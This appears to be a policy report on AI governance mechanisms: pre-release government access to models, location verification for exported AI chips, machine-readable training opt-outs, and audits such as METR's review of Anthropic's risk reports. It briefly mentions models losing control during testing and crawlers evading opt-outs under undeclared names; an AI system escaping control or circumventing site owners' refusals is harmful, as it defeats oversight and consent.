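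Companies soon had reason to doubt that they could refuse. On 12 June the government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban a possible preview of how regulation would work. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models and restored them on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). OpenAI said it did not want this to become the normal process. The administration reportedly completed its framework in August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

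The table compares this access with the quarterly reports that Commerce had proposed in 2024.

| | Quarterly compute reports | Access before release |
|---|---|---|
| When the government learns of a model | When the company plans or begins training | Up to 30 days before release |
| Evidence of what it can do | The company's own test results | Officials can test the model themselves |
| Capable models below 10^26 FLOP | Missed | Can be included, depending on the unpublished criteria |
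| Models the company keeps for its own use | Included if above the threshold | Apparently not included |

Access to a model gives officials much better information about its dangers than a compute report does. A few days of testing might show whether the model can break into a bank, which a report of 2 × 10^26 FLOP doesn't show. Access also avoids the problem in Kaplan's figures, because officials can ask for an efficient model as easily as a wasteful one. But 30 days is short, and by then the company has already spent the money and customers are waiting, so there is strong pressure to approve the release.

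Compute reports would have been more useful for anticipating new models. Officials would have known who was building large clusters, who planned to train on them and how well each company protected its weights, months before there was anything to test. They would also have known about models that companies use only internally, which matters because a model can do damage before its release. The losses of control in California's complaint happened during testing, when a process that starts with a planned release might not yet have begun.

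## Location checks for exported AI chips

A duty to report training runs does not apply to developers in China, so the United States also tries to limit how many advanced chips they can buy. It restricts exports of the best AI chips, most of which Nvidia designs, but smugglers evade the restrictions. Location verification would help expose smuggling. A quick enough reply from a chip to a message would show that the chip is roughly where its buyer promised to keep it.

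### How the chips get to China

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how chips are usually smuggled into China. A shell company or distributor legally imports them into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that has studied location checks, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China within three months. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has very limited resources for tracing such shipments across several countries.

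Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. Both sides now accept that smuggling happens, but it remains an open question whether a technical check would catch much of it.

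### Timing a chip's reply

The main proposal works as follows.

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark is at most

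*d* = 200 × *t*/2 = 100*t* km.

A reply after 30 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 3,000 km. The chip can't prepare its answer in advance because the number is random. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away than it is, but can't make the signal travel faster.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the buyer said the chip would be in Malaysia. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, and Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away.

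| Reply time | Greatest possible distance | What the landmark can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | The chip is in or near Singapore |
| 8 ms | 800 km | The chip is not in mainland China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | The chip could be in Malaysia or in Shenzhen |

Replies take longer than the theoretical minimum because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. A chip 300 km away might take 8 milliseconds to reply instead of 3. The check therefore needs landmarks fairly close to the data centres. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to identify a building, but usually good enough to tell Malaysia from China. GPS would be more precise, but its signals don't get through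 data-centre walls reliably and are easy to fake.

The system looks cheap. Transformer cites IAPS estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 new landmark servers. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, around 1% or less of the value of the chips that the Financial Times traced to China in three months. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips with servers rented from Google, so existing data centres might be able to host many of the landmarks.

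### What a timed reply cannot establish

A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or still in its box. Suppose a country has imported 100,000 chips, smugglers have taken 500 of them, and 2% of the rest are offline on any given day for ordinary reasons. Officials would see 2,490 unresponsive chips, about one in five of them smuggled. If they waited a month and only 0.1% of the legitimate chips were still unresponsive, the list would shrink to about 600, of which 500 had been smuggled. Waiting would save inspectors a lot of wasted time, but it would give smugglers a month's head start.

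Either list would still be much better than no list. But someone has to visit the data centre and ask where the missing chips are, and there will be nobody to ask if the chips went to a shell company that has already closed.

A successful reply doesn't prove that the chip is near the landmark. If an attacker extracts the secret key from a chip in China, a computer near the landmark can answer in the chip's place. The check also can't identify who is using the chip. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the committee, raised reports of Chinese developers remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would pass every location check because they are where their owners said they would be.

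### From governable chips to the Chip Security Act

Location checks are what is left of a much more ambitious research programme. After a 2020 report called for secure hardware for AI, researchers worked out how chips could help enforce rules. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips should occasionally save traces of the model they were training, so that inspectors could later check whether the developer had kept to agreed limits. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security described chips that would need a regularly renewed licence to keep working. That month RAND examined a similar licence, along with a limit on how many chips a buyer could connect, which would allow small groups of chips but not a supercomputer. Governments could have used such functions to enforce a compute threshold without waiting for companies to report.

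In early May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters that he was planning a bill under which chips would have to verify their location and would not start up without a proper export licence. He and a bipartisan group of House colleagues then supported a much narrower bill, the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Senate version that month.

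| Function | Research proposals, 2023–2024 | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Prove where the chip is | Yes, by timed replies | Required in the May 2025 text, 180 days after enactment |
| Record what the chip computes | Yes, for later inspection | Not required |
| Limit how many chips work together | Yes | Not required |
| Stop working without a licence | Yes | Not required; the bill states that it requires no kill switch |

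A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. The May 2025 text left some room for the older ideas by telling the Commerce Department to study further mechanisms, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. A chip that works differently after being smuggled is hard to distinguish from one with a kill switch, so foreign buyers had some reason to be suspicious. The original bill also required exporters to tell the government if they learned that a chip had been diverted, an ordinary reporting duty that needs no new technology.

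Legislators then weakened the location requirement too. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a new version of the bill in March 2026, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares it with the original. The new version extended the deadline from 180 days to one year. It also made location checks one of about four options, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and let the Commerce Department decide which to require. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that inspections must be random or at very short notice, or a company can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. This is a good objection, although the Commerce Department could add surprise visits in its own rules.

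The March text also requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible on the day the law takes effect. The bill therefore couldn't force Nvidia to redesign its chips. A June 2026 amendment to the annual defence bill was even more cautious, since it begins with an assessment by the Commerce Department.

### Feasibility, back doors and trust

Supporters argued from the start that the technology already existed. Critics replied that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years, so the 180-day deadline was unrealistic. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute answered that Nvidia's documentation showed the necessary key was already in its processors, and IAPS thought the whole system might take as little as six months. The dispute is mostly about firmware and landmark servers. The H100 demonstration suggests that the supporters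 were right about the hardware, but it doesn't show that the system would work reliably across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners would prefer not to cooperate.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, asked for a full technical review in July 2025 and in March 2026 called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia privately disagreed. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview with MIT Technology Review, he recalls that the company's representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it. But by then Nvidia had released software that could locate its chips, which makes Foster's account easy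 to believe.

Nvidia's public objection was more about trust than feasibility. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia answered that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should never have them. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake, and warned that hackers could exploit any such control.

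The objections about back doors and kill switches largely didn't apply to the Chip Security Act, because a timed reply needs neither and doesn't reveal the data on the chip. But Nvidia also feared losing sales, and that fear doesn't depend on how the mechanism works. A Gulf ministry choosing between suppliers may not care whether Americans can turn a chip off or only see where it is. Transformer notes that such customers might turn to Huawei, although Huawei's chips remained far behind in quality and supply.

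The Chinese government objected to a feature meant mainly to stop people from smuggling chips into China. It also had a commercial reason to raise doubts about Nvidia, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But its worry about hidden controls had some basis, since American think tanks had been publishing designs for them. When senators moved in July 2026 to add the measure and two other export-control bills to the defence bill, the Chinese embassy complained of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

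Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that location checks make sense only if the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and he was not sure that it would for much longer. The Trump administration's July 2025 action plan had called for exploring location verification, but the administration later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China.

### What companies and officials built without a law

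Google was already tracking its own AI chips when Congress took up the subject. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that the company tracked them across its data centres for security reasons. This was easier than tracking exported chips, because Google owns both the chips and the buildings and doesn't have to guard against an owner who might lie about where the chips are.

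According to an August 2025 Reuters report, American officials used a cruder method, secretly putting tracking devices in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. Some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside the servers. Such devices can provide evidence for a prosecution, but officials have to suspect a shipment before it leaves, and a smuggler who finds the tracker can throw it away.

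Nvidia followed in December 2025, when it described optional software that tracks the location of its AI chips (GPUs), as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported. The software estimates location by comparing the timing of messages between the customer's machines and Nvidia's servers. According to TechRound, the location feature would come first to Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, while the company considered options for older chips. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* also lists uses unrelated to smuggling, such as tracking power use and finding hotspots before they slow the chips down or wear them out.

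These other uses gave honest data centres a reason to install the software, but a smuggler could leave it off. Nvidia made the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, generally available at no cost in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), but installing it was still voluntary.

Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool partly compulsory as pressure from Congress grew. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips)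 outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) adds that the tool will verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small share of the millions of AI chips Nvidia sells each year. Voltgrid News reports that the company gave no start date for the new requirement.

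The requirement could work well against a neocloud that buys 10,000 chips and secretly passes 2,000 on to a Chinese customer. Nvidia knows how many it sold, so it can ask why 2,000 never reported. Nvidia also has leverage, because a neocloud that refuses may not get the next generation of chips. The requirement is much less likely to catch the shell companies that Grunewald describes, which may buy through distributors and never intend to run a data centre. No one outside Nvidia seems to have published a test of the software against a customer trying to cheat it.

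Nvidia also decides how the check works and which customers must use it, although it profits from sales to the companies it is checking. Audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security would reduce this problem if officials could see the raw records and not just Nvidia's summary.

### The defence bill in December 2026

Supporters of the Chip Security Act tried to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That vote is weak evidence of support for tracking chips, because it was on $1.15 trillion of military spending.

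In September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the bill's limits on chip exports to China, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The provisions they opposed included the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A sales ban would cost Nvidia much more than a location check it had already built.

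Scott backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his approval was the last the measures needed to join the defence package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed and expected to release the text within days.

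As of 5 December, neither a mandate nor a study appears to have become law. A mandate looks likely, but it may not require the check that researchers designed. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as directing the Commerce Department to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text keeps that choice, officials could accept regular stock lists from data centres instead of requiring chips to respond to timed messages. They could also make Nvidia's software the standard, which would be the quickest way to comply, but other chipmakers would need their own tools.

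Neither choice would affect Chinese developers who rent chips abroad. The Commerce Department has separate new rules on remote access, which Martin reports Nvidia plans to apply worldwide, and the AI Overwatch Act also has a provision on it. Those rules depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. Commerce proposed requiring this kind of identity check in January 2024 but never finished the rule.

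## Machine-readable opt-outs from AI training

AI developers collect much of their training text and pictures from the public web, usually without asking anyone. A machine-readable opt-out is a notice, on a website or inside a file, that tells their software not to use the content for training. The most common one is robots.txt, a text file that site owners have used since 1994 to direct crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages in bulk. Suppose a newspaper wants to appear in Google's search results but doesn't want OpenAI to train on its articles. It could publish this file:

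```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: Googlebot
```

The first line names OpenAI's training crawler, and the second closes the whole site to it. The third names Google's search crawler, with no restriction below it. The newspaper could leave out the third line, because a crawler may fetch anything that no rule forbids.

Under that default, the newspaper has to name every AI crawler it wants to keep out, and new ones keep appearing. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that among sites with rules for particular crawlers, 19.9% named OpenAI's GPTBot but only 8.8% named Meta's crawler, so more than half of the sites that named GPTBot had no rule naming Meta's. A site can refuse all crawlers at once, but then it also shuts out search engines.

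A robots.txt file applies to a whole website rather than to a particular work, and a photographer can't edit the file of every newspaper that publishes her picture. If 20 sites show the picture and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing AI crawlers, there is an 88% chance that at least one site allows them, and a developer needs only one copy.

Robots.txt doesn't govern what happens to a page after someone has fetched it. Google made this point in October 2026, according to *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026). The nonprofit Common Crawl publishes a huge archive of web pages that many developers train on, and blocking GPTBot doesn't keep a page out of that archive.

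Robots.txt is only a request. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's argument that OpenAI had bypassed a technical barrier by ignoring the file. He compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

### Who refused, and who made the choice

OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, and large publishers reacted quickly. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) used archived copies of robots.txt files and terms of service to track how the rules had changed on 14,000 web domains whose pages appear in three public training collections.

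In April 2023, hardly any of the websites in three collections of AI training text restricted AI crawlers. A year later, robots.txt restrictions covered more than 5% of all the text in C4, one of those collections, and more than a quarter of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, so a crawler that read only robots.txt would have missed most of those refusals. The restrictions could not remove text that developers had already collected, so they mainly affected later models and companies that had not yet built a collection.

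Most ordinary websites still don't opt out of AI training. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports an October 2026 crawl of 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites. The share opting out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These figures are somewhat underestimated because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, which excludes sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak registry, which avoids this problem, 4.30% opted out.

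Lawenda also compared each file with the templates of companies that host or build websites, to find out who had written it. Such companies had set 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones by default. Settings that were on by default reached 60% to 95% of a company's sites, while settings that owners had to switch on reached at most 2.1%.

Most site owners have probably never considered whether to allow AI training on their content. A developer could argue that a shopkeeper who never saw the opt-out setting has not refused, but a site without an opt-out is no better evidence of what its owner wants. The company that chooses the default largely decides how much of the web is available for training.

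Many opt-outs are also incomplete. Among sites that named crawlers in robots.txt, only 18% in Hungary and 53% in Poland also blocked Common Crawl's crawler. An owner who blocks only GPTBot may believe that OpenAI can't get the site's content, even though anyone can download a copy from Common Crawl.

### How far crawlers comply

The large companies' training crawlers have mostly obeyed opt-outs. *Web Crawler Restrictions* cites tests in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the instructions as written. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises a study that found only moderate compliance among AI bots and attributed some violations to impostors using another bot's name.

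In one of the larger experiments, Kim and colleagues at Duke University changed the robots.txt rules on their university's websites in 2025 and used 40 days of server logs to follow 130 bots that identified themselves. The bots complied less often as the rules got stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. This may partly explain why studies disagree. Companies often distinguish fetching a page to answer a user's question from collecting pages for training, and some think robots.txt doesn't apply to such fetches.

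More recently, *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) put the share of AI fetchers in Europe that ignored the file at 15%. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to some 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and that only 0.15% were for robots.txt. That is still 1.5 million requests, or around 1,000 a day for each property. A crawler needs to check the file only about once a day, so the low percentage isn't evidence of disobedience, though a crawler can also read the file and ignore it.

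Server logs also can't show what content an AI company gets from third parties. Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company that works with publishers, told Digiday that AI companies had not promised to avoid Common Crawl or material bought from outside scrapers.

### Proposed successors to robots.txt

Proposals to replace or extend robots.txt differ mainly in whether the opt-out applies to a location on the web or to the work itself.

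| Proposal | What it attaches to | Who has to act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) | A site or page | Site owner; AI developer | Shipped, but rare |
| Opt-out inside Content Credentials | An image, video or other file | Creator; every site that handles the file; AI developer | Shipped in Adobe's tools; little sign that other developers obey it |
| AI Preferences | A site, path or single response | Site owner; AI developer | Proposed; two working-group drafts |
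| Shared training line | A site or path in robots.txt | Site owner; AI developer | Proposed; four large developers have promised support |
| Really Simple Licensing (RSL) | A site or collection, through a link to a licence | Publisher; a developer willing to accept the terms | Shipped by publishers; no large AI developer appears to have agreed to pay under it |

TDMRep, the text and data mining reservation protocol, lets a site refuse all such mining without naming any crawler. It was written with EU copyright law in mind, but Lawenda found TDMRep opt-out files on only 1 to 173 domains per country.

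Content Credentials, the signed records of a file's origin, can include a statement that nobody may train on the file. This is closer to what the photographer needs, because the refusal is attached to her picture and goes with it to all 20 websites. But it works only if those websites keep the record, and social networks often strip it. IPTC's data-mining field for photographs has the same weakness.

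The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, began work on AI Preferences about two years ago. One draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines terms such as "AI training" and states that its contents do not yet reflect consensus. The other, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), lets a server send "train-ai=n" with a page or in robots.txt. The group has spent most of its time on definitions, especially for AI systems that look up a page to answer a question. According to IETF notes from March 2026, it is not building any means of enforcement.

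On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support for a simpler version that Anthropic's Kevin Kelley had submitted to the IETF that day. A site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt rule, but addresses it to "__usage_ai-training" instead of a crawler. Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the proposal has no official standing, since anyone can submit a draft and the IETF receives more than 1,000 a year. But it may become the standard in practice if site owners write these rules and the largest developers read them.

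The single opt-out line would spare website owners from updating a long list of crawlers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, Microsoft will start supporting it on 1 February 2027 and Google in early 2027. OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, and Anthropic has begun adding support. Meta has not committed to it.

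*Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) points out that the same line will have different effects at different companies. Google will also treat it as refusing "grounding", in which Gemini uses a page to support an answer, unless the site gives Google a separate instruction. Microsoft will treat training and grounding as separate choices. The line doesn't stop crawling. Existing rules addressed to all crawlers don't count as a training preference, so every site owner who wants this protection has to edit the file.

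Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers working on standards, objected that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher refuses. He also said that backing the draft before the IETF had reviewed it was "the antithesis" of the standards process. His first objection matters more, because a better-written notice won't help the many owners who never write one.

RSL lets websites set conditions for AI use instead of only allowing or refusing it. Reddit, Yahoo and other web companies backed its launch in September 2025. It adds a link in robots.txt to licence terms, which can allow free use with credit or set a fee per crawl or per answer. A developer that refuses to pay can still ignore the link.

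### OpenAI's Media Manager

OpenAI had promised a much more ambitious opt-out than a line in a text file. Media Manager, announced on 7 May 2024, would let creators identify their works and say whether OpenAI could train on them. *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* (Goldman, 2024) reported that the company planned to have the tool ready by 2025. It was meant to recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video across many sources, so it could have dealt with the 20 copies of the photographer's picture.

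Musicians and others complained immediately that the offer did nothing about works OpenAI had already copied. In August 2024 a spokesperson said the tool was still in development, but OpenAI did not release it by the deadline. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) quotes a former employee who told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority", and could not remember anyone working on it.

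OpenAI does not appear to have released Media Manager or announced its cancellation since then. Its October 2026 post about the shared training line doesn't mention Media Manager. The newer promise is far easier to keep, because OpenAI only has to read another rule in a file its crawlers already fetch. For Media Manager, OpenAI would have had to recognise altered copies of millions of works and determine who owned them.

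Even a working version of OpenAI's opt-out tool would have left most of the effort to creators. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs a group that certifies AI companies for training on licensed data, objected that "most creators will never even hear about it, let alone use it" (PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025)). He expected AI companies to use such a tool to defend training on the work of everyone who hadn't opted out. Lawenda's figure of at most 2.1% for settings that owners must switch on suggests he was right that few would use it.

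### From asking to blocking and charging

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, can refuse a crawler's request before it reaches the site. In July 2025 it began asking owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. It also started testing a system called "pay per crawl".

1. A crawler asks for a page.
2. Cloudflare identifies the crawler and answers with a price and the web's long-neglected code 402, "Payment Required".
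3. If the company agrees to pay, its crawler repeats the request and receives the page. Otherwise it gets nothing.

Unlike robots.txt, blocking works without the crawler's cooperation, but Cloudflare has to recognise the crawler first. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that the AI search company Perplexity was fetching pages from sites that had refused its declared crawler. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for another licensing protocol, Perplexity did this under undeclared names and from changing networks. Cloudflare had run a test with new websites that no search engine had indexed and whose robots.txt refused all bots. When its staff asked Perplexity about those sites, Perplexity described their contents. Perplexity denied wrongdoing and said that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's.

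A site that blocks crawlers can also lose readers. More than a third of the crawler requests that Cloudflare classified came from bots that serve several purposes, such as search and training. A small site that blocks such a bot to prevent training may disappear from search results. Longpre and colleagues had warned that publishers using robots.txt to stop commercial developers would also shut out archives and researchers.

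Charging for crawls will probably help large publishers more than small ones. At a hypothetical price of one cent a page, a newspaper with 500,000 articles would earn $5,000 from a full crawl, while a blogger with 200 posts would earn $2. Cloudflare does not seem to have published how much AI companies have paid through its system. A large publisher can usually get more by negotiating a licence directly.

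### The EU gives a refusal legal force

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive permits anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, including commercially, unless the rightholder has reserved that use in an appropriate way. For content on the public web, the rightholder can do this by machine-readable means. If the reservation is valid, a developer needs permission.

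The AI Act builds on this by requiring providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting such refusals. According to Digital Policy Alert, companies that sign the EU's matching code of practice promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt and that they will comply with opt-out protocols adopted by European or international standards bodies. This makes robots.txt more than a request for those companies, although it is still a poor way to identify individual works. The Commission does not appear to have penalised any provider under these rules by early December 2026.

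Courts have disagreed about what counts as machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the German nonprofit that compiled a large collection of image links, for downloading his picture from a stock agency's website. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated programs. In September 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under a separate exception for research, but suggested that a sentence in plain language might be machine-readable because AI can understand it. In December 2025 the appeal court also ruled for LAION, but held that such a sentence did not count as machine-readable in 2021, given the software then available.

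In *AI and copyright*, González Otero describes the remaining problem as moving from "machine-readable" to "machine-actionable" opt-outs, which a program can act on without a lawyer to interpret them. The appeal court's reasoning leaves some doubt about newer cases, since a language model in 2026 can easily read a website's terms. But having a model interpret every site's terms would be expensive, and it would sometimes get them wrong.

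In October 2024, an Amsterdam court held that Dutch publishers had not validly reserved their rights against HowardsHome, a media-monitoring company, because their robots.txt files named several AI crawlers but not the one it used. On this strict reading, a publisher that leaves out a crawler may lose a legal right as well as a practical defence.

The EU's highest court has not settled these questions, and its first case on generative AI, brought by the Hungarian publisher Like Company against Google, may not settle them either. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court on 3 November that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. He discussed them anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional.

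### The Commission's missing list

The Commission wants to publish a list of opt-out protocols that providers must recognise, and to review it at least every two years, according to IE-Forum. It closed a consultation on the list in January 2026. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We ?*, from an association of picture agencies, reports that the consultation evaluated seven protocols and found strong disagreement. Participants disagreed again at a workshop in June, and the Commission postponed the second workshop. The list was due in late 2026 but does not appear to have been published by 5 December.

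Developers object to the burden of reading many signals that may contradict each other. A picture's metadata might forbid training while the website's robots.txt allows it, and a developer then has to guess which one the copyright owner wrote. In *Copyright & AI*, a post on a technology industry association's blog, De Champris (2026) argues that none of the seven protocols is suitable. He says that a refusal stored in a file is easy to alter, is often stripped out and can't reliably show who owns the work. He wants the Commission to leave the choice to bodies such as the IETF.

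He is right about stripping, but AI companies that also run social networks could do something about it. Waiting for the IETF also favours developers, because they can keep training on works whose owners have no practical way to refuse. Still, a long official list could burden small developers, which would have to support every protocol on it, while a company like Google could spread the cost over many products.

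Both sides say they want a common standard. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, argues that the opt-out system can work only if refusals are standardised and machine-readable. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) also complains that there is no agreed standard, but adds that AI developers don't respect the tools that already exist. It proposes a public EU registry of opt-outs.

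A study for the Commission found that a registry could use technology that recognises a work even after someone renames or reformats it, according to Out-Law News. A photographer could then opt out once for every copy and every developer, which is close to what OpenAI had promised with Media Manager. But she would still have to know about the registry and register her work, and the registry's operators would need a way to stop people from registering pictures they don't own.

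## What became of ten mechanisms proposed in 2020

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended ten mechanisms in April 2020, before anyone knew which would be adopted. Following all ten is a fairer test than surveying famous fixes. Watermarks, model cards and chip tracking are well known partly because they had some success, so a survey of such fixes probably makes adoption look easier than it is.

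The paper had 59 authors from universities, think tanks and companies such as OpenAI, Google and Intel. The first author, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI. His co-author Jack Clark later co-founded Anthropic, and another co-author, Elizabeth Barnes, founded METR, the nonprofit that now reviews Anthropic's risk reports.

By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders usually could not tell whether a company was following them. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that people board aeroplanes because they trust the laws, norms and institutions around aviation, not because of the manufacturer's publicity about safety. They wanted AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that others could test against evidence, such as "nobody can recover a patient's record from this model" rather than "we take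 privacy seriously".

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) sorts its ten mechanisms into three groups. The four institutional mechanisms, which concern people's incentives, are outside audits, red-team exercises, bounties and incident sharing. The three software mechanisms are audit trails, interpretability and privacy-preserving machine learning. The three hardware mechanisms are secure chips, precise measurement of computation, and computing power for universities.

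Many of the requests were modest. The 2020 paper recommended a task force on audits and a pilot of bounties, and a company could agree to both without letting anyone check anything. The statuses below therefore describe how far AI developers have adopted each mechanism, whether or not anyone carried out the specific request.

### Audits by invitation

Under the 2020 proposal, an auditor would see information that a company could not publish and then report whether the company's claims were accurate. The proposal left open whether auditors should be private experts or a public body with the power to impose penalties. The task force was supposed to work out how to run audits and who would pay for them.

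METR did much of this in 2026, but without the power. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. They also saw material including measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures on training computation, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage of METR's report quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

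Outside reviewers do find mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how people inside the company used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, METR reviewed the next risk report and thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

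However, Anthropic set the terms of these reviews and used them to make the heavy redactions in November. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny gives two examples of how close an auditor and a company can become. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

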